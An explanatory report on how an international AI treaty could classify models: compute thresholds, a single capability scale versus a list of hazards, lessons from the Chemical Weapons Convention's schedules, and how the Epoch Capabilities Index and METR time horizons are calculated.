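# One general capability scale or a list of specific hazards: how an AI treaty could classify models

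## What would an AI treaty have to classify, and why does the yardstick matter?

An AI treaty is an agreement between states to limit, inspect or forbid certain artificial intelligence models. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several, and each draft needs a rule for which models it covers. Most AI models, such as spam filters, translation programs and small chatbots that run on a phone, are harmless, and no inspectorate could visit all their makers. A treaty's classification separates these models from the ones that a developer must declare, open to inspection, restrict or never build. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this with its schedules, which are annexed lists that put chemicals into groups with different duties.

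The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an example AI treaty. Its paper *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Developers don't have to declare runs below 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must declare the run and get approval in advance, and the treaty body may monitor or pause it. Runs above 10²⁴ are illegal. Models that predate the agreement stay legal to use whatever their size, but nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train them further. Under these rules, one company could break international law while another with a similar product does not, because their training runs fall on different sides of a threshold. MIRI warns that setting a threshold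 too low would sacrifice a great deal of value, and that setting it too high would be very dangerous.

Other drafts have more classes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023. Some have one threshold and one set of duties. Others add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory may build models, and a few add an outright ban above that. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty restricts models to the joint laboratory from 10²³ operations and bans them from 2.5 × 10²⁵. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe their classes in words, as "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk, which leaves the hard part of measuring a given model and deciding which word applies for later.

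### How developers make a model and test it

What a treaty can measure depends on how a model is trained. The leading models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network, has it predict each next fragment of a word, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each error. Pretraining loss measures how badly the network predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, including any virology and programming in the text.

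In post-training, the next stage, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning to reward outputs that succeed, such as code that passes its tests. This can make a model far better at a particular kind of work without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Developers also usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. Developers and customers then add tools, such as a search engine, a place to run code, and laboratory software, and give the model more time to work on each problem.

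The same pretrained network can have several levels of ability, and a treaty has to specify which one counts. It could be that of the raw network, the product on sale, or the product with every tool attached and the refusals removed. Drafters have not settled this even for computation, the simplest yardstick. Scholefield and colleagues found disagreement over whether a limit should count pretraining alone or also later training and use. MIRI's separate cap on post-training is one answer.

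Most testing happens after training. The cheapest tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Other tests use long tasks, such as software projects, to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The most expensive tests measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Several proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review would make permission to continue depend on tests for specific dangerous abilities, including cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself).

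Treaty drafters would be relying on an immature science of testing. A change in the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, and the British government's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that tests could not certify a system as safe. The review relates the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer exam questions about biology, for example, may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would rather first decide what evidence would persuade a policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with the model could do the work, and then design tests based on that. A failed test is reassuring only if the testers got the model's best performance out of it, and MIRI lists poor elicitation, the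 failure to do so, among the field's standing problems.

### One scale or a list

A general capability scale is a single number or ladder of tiers that rates how capable a model is overall. A treaty built on one would need a separate capability threshold for each duty, such as declaring a model or admitting inspectors. A hazard-specific listing is an annex that names dangerous abilities and sets a threshold for each. The abilities might include help with biological weapons, cyberattack and autonomous operation. A model would come under the treaty if it crossed any one of the thresholds.

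A general scale and a list of hazards can lead inspectors to different models. Suppose a treaty requires inspection of every model that scores above 70 on a general scale of 100. Model A scores 45. It is mediocre at law, mathematics and programming, but its developer gave it a lot of extra training on genetic and virological data, and it can plan experiments with viruses as well as a specialist can. Model B scores 80, but its developer kept dangerous biology out of the training data, and on that subject it is no more useful than a school textbook. Under the general scale, inspectors would visit B's developer but not A's. If the treaty instead used a list with an entry for biological weapons, they would visit A's developer, and they would visit B's only if B fell under another entry, such as cyberattack.

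The case seems to favor the list, but how strongly depends on how common models like A are. If dangerous abilities nearly always rise together with general ability, such models are rare and the single scale misses little. If developers often build narrow models, trained for one field such as protein or genome design and with little general ability, the scale leaves a large gap. The list can also miss dangers, because B may have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to include, in which case its high general score was the only warning.

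Drafters who begin with a general yardstick tend to end up writing a list anyway. MIRI's agreement measures only computation, but it allows special exceptions for safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, which form a list of harmless purposes. Model A's developer could plausibly apply for the medical exception.

### Training compute as a first filter

Most existing proposals start from training compute rather than a measured capability scale or a list of hazards. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

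The case for compute is mostly about timing. MIRI would prefer thresholds on ability itself, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Compute is known in advance. A common rule of thumb puts the operations in pretraining at six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training text. For a planned model of 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments that gives

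6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is six times MIRI's limit for a ban. An official can do this sum before the developer switches on a single chip.

Compute also leaves physical traces, because it needs specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and outsiders can monitor where those chips are. MIRI's agreement would require monitoring of clusters at least as powerful as 16 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. The smallest of these would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. MIRI concedes that such small clusters probably escape reliable monitoring, and relies on the unusual length of the run to reveal it.

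Compute is a weak yardstick because a model's danger depends on what it can do, and better data and algorithms produce a more capable model from fewer operations. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and adds that newer data point to a much faster fall. Even at the slower rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would after two years yield what 9 × 10²⁴ yielded at the start. That is more than the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models of 2025 that MIRI puts at roughly 4 and 5 × 10²⁴. For this reason Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that a cap on compute would not pause AI development, even if it were set below what developers commonly use.

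MIRI proposes holding the other ingredients of ability fixed. Its agreement restricts research on algorithms, and its monitors would probably allow only methods that existed before the agreement took effect. This is coherent, but it makes compute a good stand-in for ability only inside a treaty much more intrusive than a compute limit. Drafters who do not want to restrict research have to keep changing the compute limit. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a yearly meeting in Geneva to do this, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think a review every couple of months may be necessary.

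Nobody knows where the compute threshold should start, either. The international proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review range from 10²¹ operations (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold difference. MIRI says that nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a model with any of the dangerous abilities that matter. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments, relate compute to pretraining loss, but they assume fixed algorithms and data. A forecaster would still have to work out from the loss what a model can do in the world.

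Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A treaty would need another yardstick to determine what examiners look for and what result would trigger a duty. Even as a filter, compute is closer to the general approach, because a count of operations contains no information about subject matter. If model A took less than 10²² operations to train, a compute filter would let it through without a biology test.

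### Three tests for a yardstick

A yardstick is simple if negotiators can agree on it, officials can apply it, and rival states can check one another's results. Finke, who studies the conditions under which states might relax an AI agreement, finds that conditions that are easy to verify are generally less accurate about the underlying risk. Thresholds have the same problem. Two governments can agree on a count of operations but learn very little from it about viruses. They would learn much more from a laboratory trial with novices, but they could spend a year arguing over its design.

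A yardstick resists gaming if a developer cannot change a model's class without changing how dangerous the model is. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the letter of a condition, whatever its intent. Some parties may instead want restrictions to stay in place after the danger has passed, and a state might want a rival's harmless model in a forbidden class.

Coverage of unforeseen abilities is the chance that a treaty puts a model in the right class when its danger comes from something no drafter had in mind. Of the three, it is the hardest to check in advance. Miotti and Wasil argue that nobody can anticipate every way AI could cause harm, or every ability that would make the harm possible. A list can't include an ability that nobody foresaw, and a general scale accounts for one only if it shows up in the model's general score.

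The weight each test deserves depends on how much the parties fear AI. Finke ranks accuracy first and verifiability well below it, assuming that states see AI roughly as they saw nuclear war in the 1960s. Less alarmed governments would give up less sovereignty to inspectors, so a crude yardstick that everyone can check may be the only one available to them.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

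As of early December 2026, no treaty in force classifies AI models by general capability or by listed hazards. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence sets out principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not divide models into classes. Domestic and regional law has gone further by setting thresholds for training computation. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a Biden administration executive order set a reporting duty for models trained with more than 10²⁶.

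Any treaty with real effect would need the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead. The two countries' presidents met in Washington in September 2026. The official Chinese summary, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs. Even the channel lacks a threshold, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it is unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough to use it.

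The terminology has also become less useful for classification. The White House now calls AI "super intelligence", a term that used to mean AI well beyond human ability. An executive order of 29 September defines it as everything that the term "artificial intelligence" already covered. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot*, objects that a word for all AI systems can no longer mark where closer checks begin. A treaty that borrowed this definition would cover all AI systems without classifying them.

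The talks came closest to the question of yardsticks in November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a dinner in New York that he hoped to exchange norms for testing large models with China. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网) reported the remarks in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Either kind of classification would need shared testing norms, because two states that test differently cannot agree on which side of a threshold a model falls. After the leaders met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent instead announced that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This rule governs how armed forces use AI, and it applies equally to weak and strong models. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of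 military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work in practice. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

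## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention decide what to list?

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. It is an obvious precedent for an AI treaty built on a list of hazards, but its lists of chemicals, called schedules, only determine which factories must report to the inspectors and which ones the inspectors visit. The ban itself covers every poisonous chemical, listed or not, and depends on what the chemical is for.

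### A ban based on purpose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections. Under Article II, a chemical weapon is any toxic chemical, or any precursor (an ingredient for making one), unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Munitions designed to release such chemicals also count, even when empty, as does equipment designed for use with those munitions. The treaty sets no minimum dose in defining a toxic chemical, which is any chemical whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill people or animals, temporarily disable them or permanently harm them.

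The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as missile fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control. Any other purpose is illegal under this rule, which is called the general purpose criterion. According to *What is a chemical weapon?*, a guide on the disarmament blog The Trench, the rule exists so that the treaty covers poisons that chemists may develop as well as those they already know.

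Armies developed nitrogen mustard as a blister agent, and doctors later used one form of it, HN2, as one of the first cancer drugs. Under the rule, a few grams of HN2 in a hospital are a medicine, but a drum of the same chemical in an army depot is a chemical weapon.

The rule is hard to enforce because inspectors can't see intentions. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a United Nations guide to the negotiations, explains that delegates therefore used quantity as evidence of purpose. A medical purpose could explain a few grams of a chemical but not several tonnes. But quantity only helps inspectors once they have found the right factory among thousands.

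### What puts a chemical on a schedule

Inspectors use the schedules to determine where to go. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains the schedules, states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Each schedule lists toxic chemicals in part A and precursors in part B.

Member states deciding whether to put a chemical in Schedule 1 must consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, and whether it has little or no peaceful use. They may also add a chemical that has never been a weapon if it poses a high risk because it is very poisonous, closely resembles a Schedule 1 chemical, or can be turned into one in a single production step. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have been or could be weapons but that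 industry may make in bulk.

Toxicity is a criterion for all three schedules. A chemical meets it if its toxicity and other properties "would" (Schedule 1), "could" (Schedule 2) or "might" (Schedule 3) enable its use as a weapon. The Convention doesn't define these verbs by dose or give a formula for weighing toxicity against the other criteria, so placing a chemical is a matter of judgement. Some listed chemicals aren't especially poisonous. Thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes, is in Schedule 2 because it is a precursor of mustard gas.

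Many entries cover a whole family of chemicals. The first entry in Schedule 1 describes a phosphorus compound with a fixed core and two variable parts. One part can be any of four small carbon groups, and the other can be any carbon group with up to ten carbon atoms. Unbranched chains alone give 10 × 4 = 40 possible chemicals, and branches and rings add many more. The entry names only sarin and soman, as examples, but every combination counts as listed unless the drafters exempted it. They exempted a few commercial products, including the insecticide fonofos, which would otherwise have fallen into a broad family in Schedule 2.

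Listing families of chemicals makes the list harder to evade, because a chemist who adds a carbon atom to sarin still has a Schedule 1 chemical. To close smaller loopholes, the OPCW's scientific advisers advise in the OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) that versions of a listed chemical with heavier isotopes, or with the same atoms in a mirror-image arrangement, belong in the same schedule. They also warn against relying only on registry numbers, the catalogue codes for individual compounds, since a variant may have a different number or none.

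### What the schedules require

The duties are in a separate Verification Annex. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and must make nearly all of it at one small facility. States may make any amount of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for permitted purposes, but factories must declare their work if they exceed certain amounts, and inspectors routinely visit those that exceed higher amounts.

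| Chemicals | Examples | Declaration required above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, ricin | 100 grams at a research or medical laboratory; any amount at the state's main facility | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals | Amiton, BZ | 100 kilograms (1 kilogram for BZ) | 1 tonne (10 kilograms for BZ) |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
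| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Too many to name | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A plant that makes 150 tonnes of phosgene a year must declare it but is not routinely inspected, while a laboratory that makes 150 grams of sarin for medical research must declare it and is routinely inspected. A member state that suspects a violation can also ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, whether or not any listed chemical is there.

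### Sarin, phosgene and chlorine

Sarin, phosgene and chlorine have all killed people as weapons, but the Convention treats them differently. Sarin is a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use, so it is in Schedule 1. Armies used phosgene in the First World War, which would satisfy one of the criteria for Schedule 1, but chemical companies now make it in bulk for plastics. Schedule 1's one-tonne limit would shut down an industry, so phosgene is in Schedule 3.

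Chlorine isn't on any schedule. The Trench gives two reasons. The world produces and uses more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, which would overwhelm any inspection system, and no negotiator in the late 1980s and early 1990s believed that anyone would choose it as a weapon again. Attackers later used it in Syria. The Trench wrote its guide while the OPCW was investigating whether chlorine had been used in Douma in April 2018. Under Article II, anyone who releases chlorine to hurt people is using a chemical weapon, even though chlorine isn't scheduled.

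A chemical's place on the schedules is therefore a poor guide to how likely someone is to use it. It reflects both the danger and the cost of control, and for chlorine the cost outweighed the danger. The separate ban by purpose makes this tolerable, but only if governments remember it. The Trench finds that Russia tends to stress the schedules over the general purpose criterion, and that this influences its position on chlorine. *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference* (Pearson, 2002), an account of a NATO workshop, described an "unfortunate trend" in the treaty's first five years towards a narrower view of its scope. Pearson wanted member states to affirm that Schedule 1 does not define what the treaty covers.

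### Factories that make nothing on the list

Any list can leave out something dangerous that a factory could make, so the Convention also covers unscheduled organic chemicals, shown in the last row of the table. Organic chemicals are, roughly, those that contain carbon. Any plant site that makes more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled ones a year must be declared, unless it makes only hydrocarbons or explosives. The limit is stricter for compounds with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because these elements are common in nerve and blister agents. Even this rule doesn't cover chlorine, which contains no carbon.

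The chemicals in unscheduled production are usually harmless, and inspectors are interested in the equipment. A plant that can make a complicated pesticide may be able to switch to a nerve agent. Pearson reported that a growing number of plants worldwide could make many different products, and he expected inspections of unscheduled production to become more important.

He also thought that these inspections needed different methods from those at plants that handle scheduled chemicals. Under the Verification Annex, their general aim is to check that a site's activities match its declaration, and their particular aim is to check that it has no Schedule 1 chemicals. Pearson suggested that the general aim should increasingly guide them, and he questioned whether the 24 hours inspectors get was long enough. As the Annex stands, inspectors even at these sites look in particular for chemicals already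 on the list. They would miss a new poison in an undeclared laboratory, although making it for use as a weapon would still be a crime under the treaty.

### Why the negotiators gave up toxicity classes

For much of the 1970s and 1980s, the negotiators in Geneva tried to sort chemicals by toxicity, the nearest chemical equivalent of a general capability scale. One threshold would separate the deadliest chemicals, whose only real use is in war, from less toxic ones with both military and civilian uses. A second would separate these less toxic chemicals from ordinary industrial products. Japan, Sweden, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States all proposed figures for the thresholds, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a set in 1979.

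The measure was the median lethal dose, the amount that kills half of a group of test animals. The Committee on Disarmament's *Views of the Chairman of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1982) has these classes:

| Class | Median lethal dose, injected under the skin | Median lethal exposure, inhaled |
|---|---|---|
| Super-toxic lethal chemicals | 0.5 mg/kg or less | 2,000 mg·min/m³ or less |
| Other lethal chemicals | More than 0.5 mg/kg | More than 2,000 mg·min/m³ |
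| Other harmful chemicals | More than 10 mg/kg | More than 20,000 mg·min/m³ |

For a person of 70 kilograms, the limit for a super-toxic chemical is 35 milligrams, if people react as the animals do. The inhalation figure is concentration multiplied by time, so 2,000 could mean 200 milligrams in each cubic metre of air for ten minutes. The 1982 proposal would have limited each state to one tonne of super-toxic chemicals and required it to make them at a single facility. The final treaty keeps these rules and applies them to Schedule 1.

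Supporters of toxicity classes argued for them much as people now argue for a general scale of AI capability. Bernauer records that delegates valued toxicity as an objective measure that every state could apply in roughly the same way. The classes would also cover substances that chemists had not yet made, because a new poison would fall into a class as soon as someone tested it, without a diplomatic conference.

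Some weapons didn't look dangerous on a toxicity scale. A binary weapon holds two chemicals of relatively low toxicity that mix in flight to form a nerve agent, so a treaty based only on toxicity might miss both. Incapacitants such as BZ put soldiers out of action without killing them, so a lethal dose is the wrong thing to measure. Conversely, some very poisonous chemicals make useless weapons because they decay in storage or do not survive the explosion meant to spread them. A working paper that the United Nations (1972) printed with that year's disarmament documents conceded that three of the toxic compounds it examined also had obvious peaceful uses, but argued that industry could probably replace them with less toxic ones.

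Toxicity figures were also hard to compare because laboratories used different tests, so delegations had to agree on standard animal tests in 1982. Bernauer notes that the negotiators might still have to move the threshold once they had measured sulphur mustard, to make sure that this notorious agent counted as super-toxic, so they had chosen its class before they had the measurement. As worded in 1982, the lowest toxicity class had no upper limit and would have included table salt, which also kills in a large enough dose. Negotiators could distinguish salt from a weapon only by the owner's purpose, not by its toxicity class.

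West Germany proposed a more refined scale that closely resembles a capability index. Officials would give each chemical a weighted score for the properties that make a good weapon, such as toxicity, shelf life, volatility and ability to withstand an explosion, and combine the scores into one "evaluation number". This would have dealt with poisons that make useless weapons, but not with chlorine or phosgene, because the number measured a chemical's military value and ignored its value to industry. Other states had not accepted the proposal by 1979.

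Some delegates also objected to lists, arguing that they would need constant updating and would never be complete. Japan, which favoured lists, cited the 1961 drug convention as a model and suggested separate lists for chemicals with only military uses and those that also had civilian uses. The breakthrough came in 1985, when Sweden proposed three groups of chemicals, each with inspection rules based on the risk its chemicals posed to the treaty. This risk depended on how hazardous a chemical was and what people might use it for. Negotiators also considered how listing a chemical would affect industry. They adopted the basic approach in 1986.

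The negotiators then gradually dropped the toxicity classes. The 1989 draft still contained them, and delegates were considering including super-toxic chemicals that nobody had yet turned into weapons in Schedule 2. But Bernauer observed that interest in the definitions was falling as the lists grew, because the lists served the same purpose. The final treaty has no toxicity classes and specifies no lethal doses. The section of Schedule 2 on toxic chemicals contains three named entries.

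The negotiators had been using toxicity both to set the limits of the ban and to direct inspectors. They found that purpose was a better basis for the ban, because it covered binary weapons, incapacitants and future poisons without any measurement. Lists were better for directing inspectors, because a factory manager can tell whether the plant makes phosgene without testing the chemical on animals. By using lists, the negotiators gave up automatic coverage in the inspection system, since a state has to propose each new entry and the other states have to agree.

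### Adding the Novichoks

The member states added no chemicals to the schedules for more than twenty years. They made the first additions after an attack in the English city of Salisbury on 4 March 2018, when someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June led to a death. OPCW analysts confirmed the identity of the chemical, which was not on any schedule.

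Novichoks were already illegal as weapons. Pearson wrote in 2002 that it was wrong to see them as a gap in the treaty, because the general purpose criterion covers all toxic chemicals. But an unscheduled Novichok did not count toward the one-tonne limit, and a laboratory that made a small amount did not have to declare it. Pearson's remark also shows that specialists were openly discussing these agents sixteen years before Salisbury, so the list lagged behind known dangers as well as unknown ones.

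Article XV of the Convention has a shortened procedure for technical changes to the schedules. Any member state may send a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who circulates and evaluates it. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, then makes a recommendation. If it recommends adoption and no member state objects within 90 days, the change passes without a vote. One state's objection can delay the change but can't veto it, because the proposal then goes to the full conference of member states, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.

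The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1(A) on 16 October 2018. The Director-General issued an evaluation on 14 December, and the Council recommended adoption on 14 January 2019, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). One member state objected within the 90-day limit, so the decision went to the conference.

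Russia had meanwhile made its own proposal on 29 November 2018. According to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), this also met an objection, and Russia submitted a modified version in September 2019 after talks with the other three governments. Its Novichok entries were much narrower than the Western ones. In one family, the Western text allowed carbon groups of up to ten atoms, while the Russian text allowed only one or two. But Russia also listed a Novichok that neither Western family covered, as well as a different class of poisons, the carbamates.

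The conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019. The Director-General notified member states on 10 December, and the new entries took effect 180 days later, on 7 June 2020, as the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) sets out. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), published that January, told governments what they would have to declare.

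The new rules took effect 27 months after the attack. That delay is tolerable for nerve agents, because chemists seldom invent new ones and the Convention's ban on toxic chemicals intended for weapons applied throughout, whether or not they were listed. An AI treaty would have less time. MIRI's cautious estimate is that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall almost twelvefold in 27 months.

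### Molecules and models

Following the Convention's design, an AI treaty could forbid anyone to build or use a model for mass killing, whatever the model's class, and use its classification to decide whom to inspect. Errors in the classification would then matter less, as they did with chlorine and the Novichoks. A catch-all clause for unlisted AI abilities would rest on the same idea, as would a design that uses a general scale and a list in separate layers. The treaty could also weigh danger against peaceful use, as the Convention's schedules do. It might allow a model that helps hospitals design drugs, subject to frequent inspections, but ban an equally dangerous model with no civilian use.

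Purpose would be harder to judge for AI models, though. The Convention relies on quantity to reveal intentions, because a chemical attack on any scale takes a lot of material and a hospital needs very little. A trained model is a computer file that can be copied at almost no cost, so inspectors could not judge its purpose by quantity. A school's copy for biology lessons may be identical to a terrorist group's. Inspectors could look at records of how people used the model, but these can be private, and a group that runs a copy on its own computers may keep none.

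The larger difference is that a molecule has a fixed identity. A competent chemist with a sample of sarin can prove what it is, and its owner can't make it more poisonous without turning it into a different chemical, so an entry that was right in 1997 is still right. Testers can only estimate what a model can do, and the model can change after they leave. A model could pass a test for biological hazards in March, get a few weeks of extra training on virology, and be much more dangerous in April under the same name.

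Toxicity was also an estimate, and the negotiators avoided further disputes over test animals and thresholds by listing substances instead of measuring a property. A hazard-specific AI treaty would list dangerous abilities, which are properties, so someone would still have to measure each one in each model and defend the threshold, as the negotiators had to do for lethal doses. In that respect, its list would resemble the abandoned toxicity classes more than the schedules, which makes the analogy awkward for supporters of such a treaty.

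A list of individual models might work for a dangerous model that is already public, since software can recognise an exact copy of a file, but it would fail as soon as someone trained the copy a little further and changed its parameters. Chemists solved the equivalent problem by listing families of chemicals, because they can expect a close relative of sarin to behave like sarin. Nobody can yet define such families for models, because two networks with the same design and the same number of parameters can differ completely in the information they can provide about viruses, depending on what their developers trained them on.

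## How is a single score for general capability calculated?

A treaty with a general capability scale would need a way to calculate each model's position from test results. Two such calculations dominate public discussion of AI progress. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on dozens of benchmarks, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons.

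### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A plain average of test scores would make a poor index. Testers run different benchmarks on different models, and 60% on a hard benchmark can be a better result than 90% on an easy one. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. Their usual solution is item response theory, which estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the exams together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to AI models with this formula:

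expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope, α, describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models become more capable, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If a model's ECI equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score on that benchmark is one half.

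Take two real benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. Model X has an ECI of 140 and model Y an ECI of 150. For Y on ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.97)), or 72%. Epoch AI's figures for all four combinations are:

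| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Model X, ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model Y, ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |

Y's capability is ten points higher than X's in both columns, but its lead is 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other. A steep benchmark separates models well when their capability is close to its difficulty, and poorly otherwise. For a model's score to rise from 20% to 80%, its ECI must increase by about 13 points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

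In practice nobody knows C, D or α beforehand, so Epoch AI takes a large, incomplete table of scores and searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once. Models tested on several benchmarks link them together. Suppose a third model scores 59% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI. The first score alone implies an ECI of 150, and the second implies 145. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, ARC-AGI should get about seven times the weight because it is steeper, and the best estimate is about 146.

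Epoch AI publishes a score only for models with at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90%, because a result near either end contains little information. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives each model a 90% credible interval, a range that should contain the model's true position nine times out of ten if the formula is right. The scale is set by convention, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and every other model placed relative to these two.

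The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It is calculated only from benchmark scores, so a model that became highly capable with little computation would still get a high ECI, whereas a compute threshold would miss it. Governments might ask who controls the formula, because Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of DeepMind's safety researchers helped write the paper. Epoch AI describes the index as an independent product and publishes the code, so a government that doubted this could run the calculation itself.

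### Scores at the frontier

Epoch AI published these scores, using data from 1 September 2026. The table lists the four highest-scoring models, the best Chinese model and the best Google DeepMind model.

| Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
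| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google DeepMind | 157.1 | 155.2 to 159.6 |

The top four intervals overlap almost completely, so the data cannot show which of these models is the most capable. Newer models have since scored higher. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

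The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Among non-reasoning models, it rose by 6 points a year. At the faster rate, a six-point interval covers about five months of progress.

### Time horizons

METR's measure begins with people. Skilled workers attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long the successful ones take. A model then attempts the same tasks. It usually succeeds at the short ones and fails at the long ones, and METR fits a curve to the results:

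chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, and β is 0.6 with logarithms to base 2. The model should complete 77% of half-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate should reach 80% only on tasks of 24 minutes or less. A treaty that set a two-hour threshold without specifying a success rate would therefore be ambiguous, because this model's horizon is five times longer at a 50% success rate than at 80%.

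METR has revised the tasks repeatedly because models keep becoming too capable for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the current public version uses the original method with a larger set of tasks. Using this version, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, and every 130.8 days since 2023. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's at 719 minutes.

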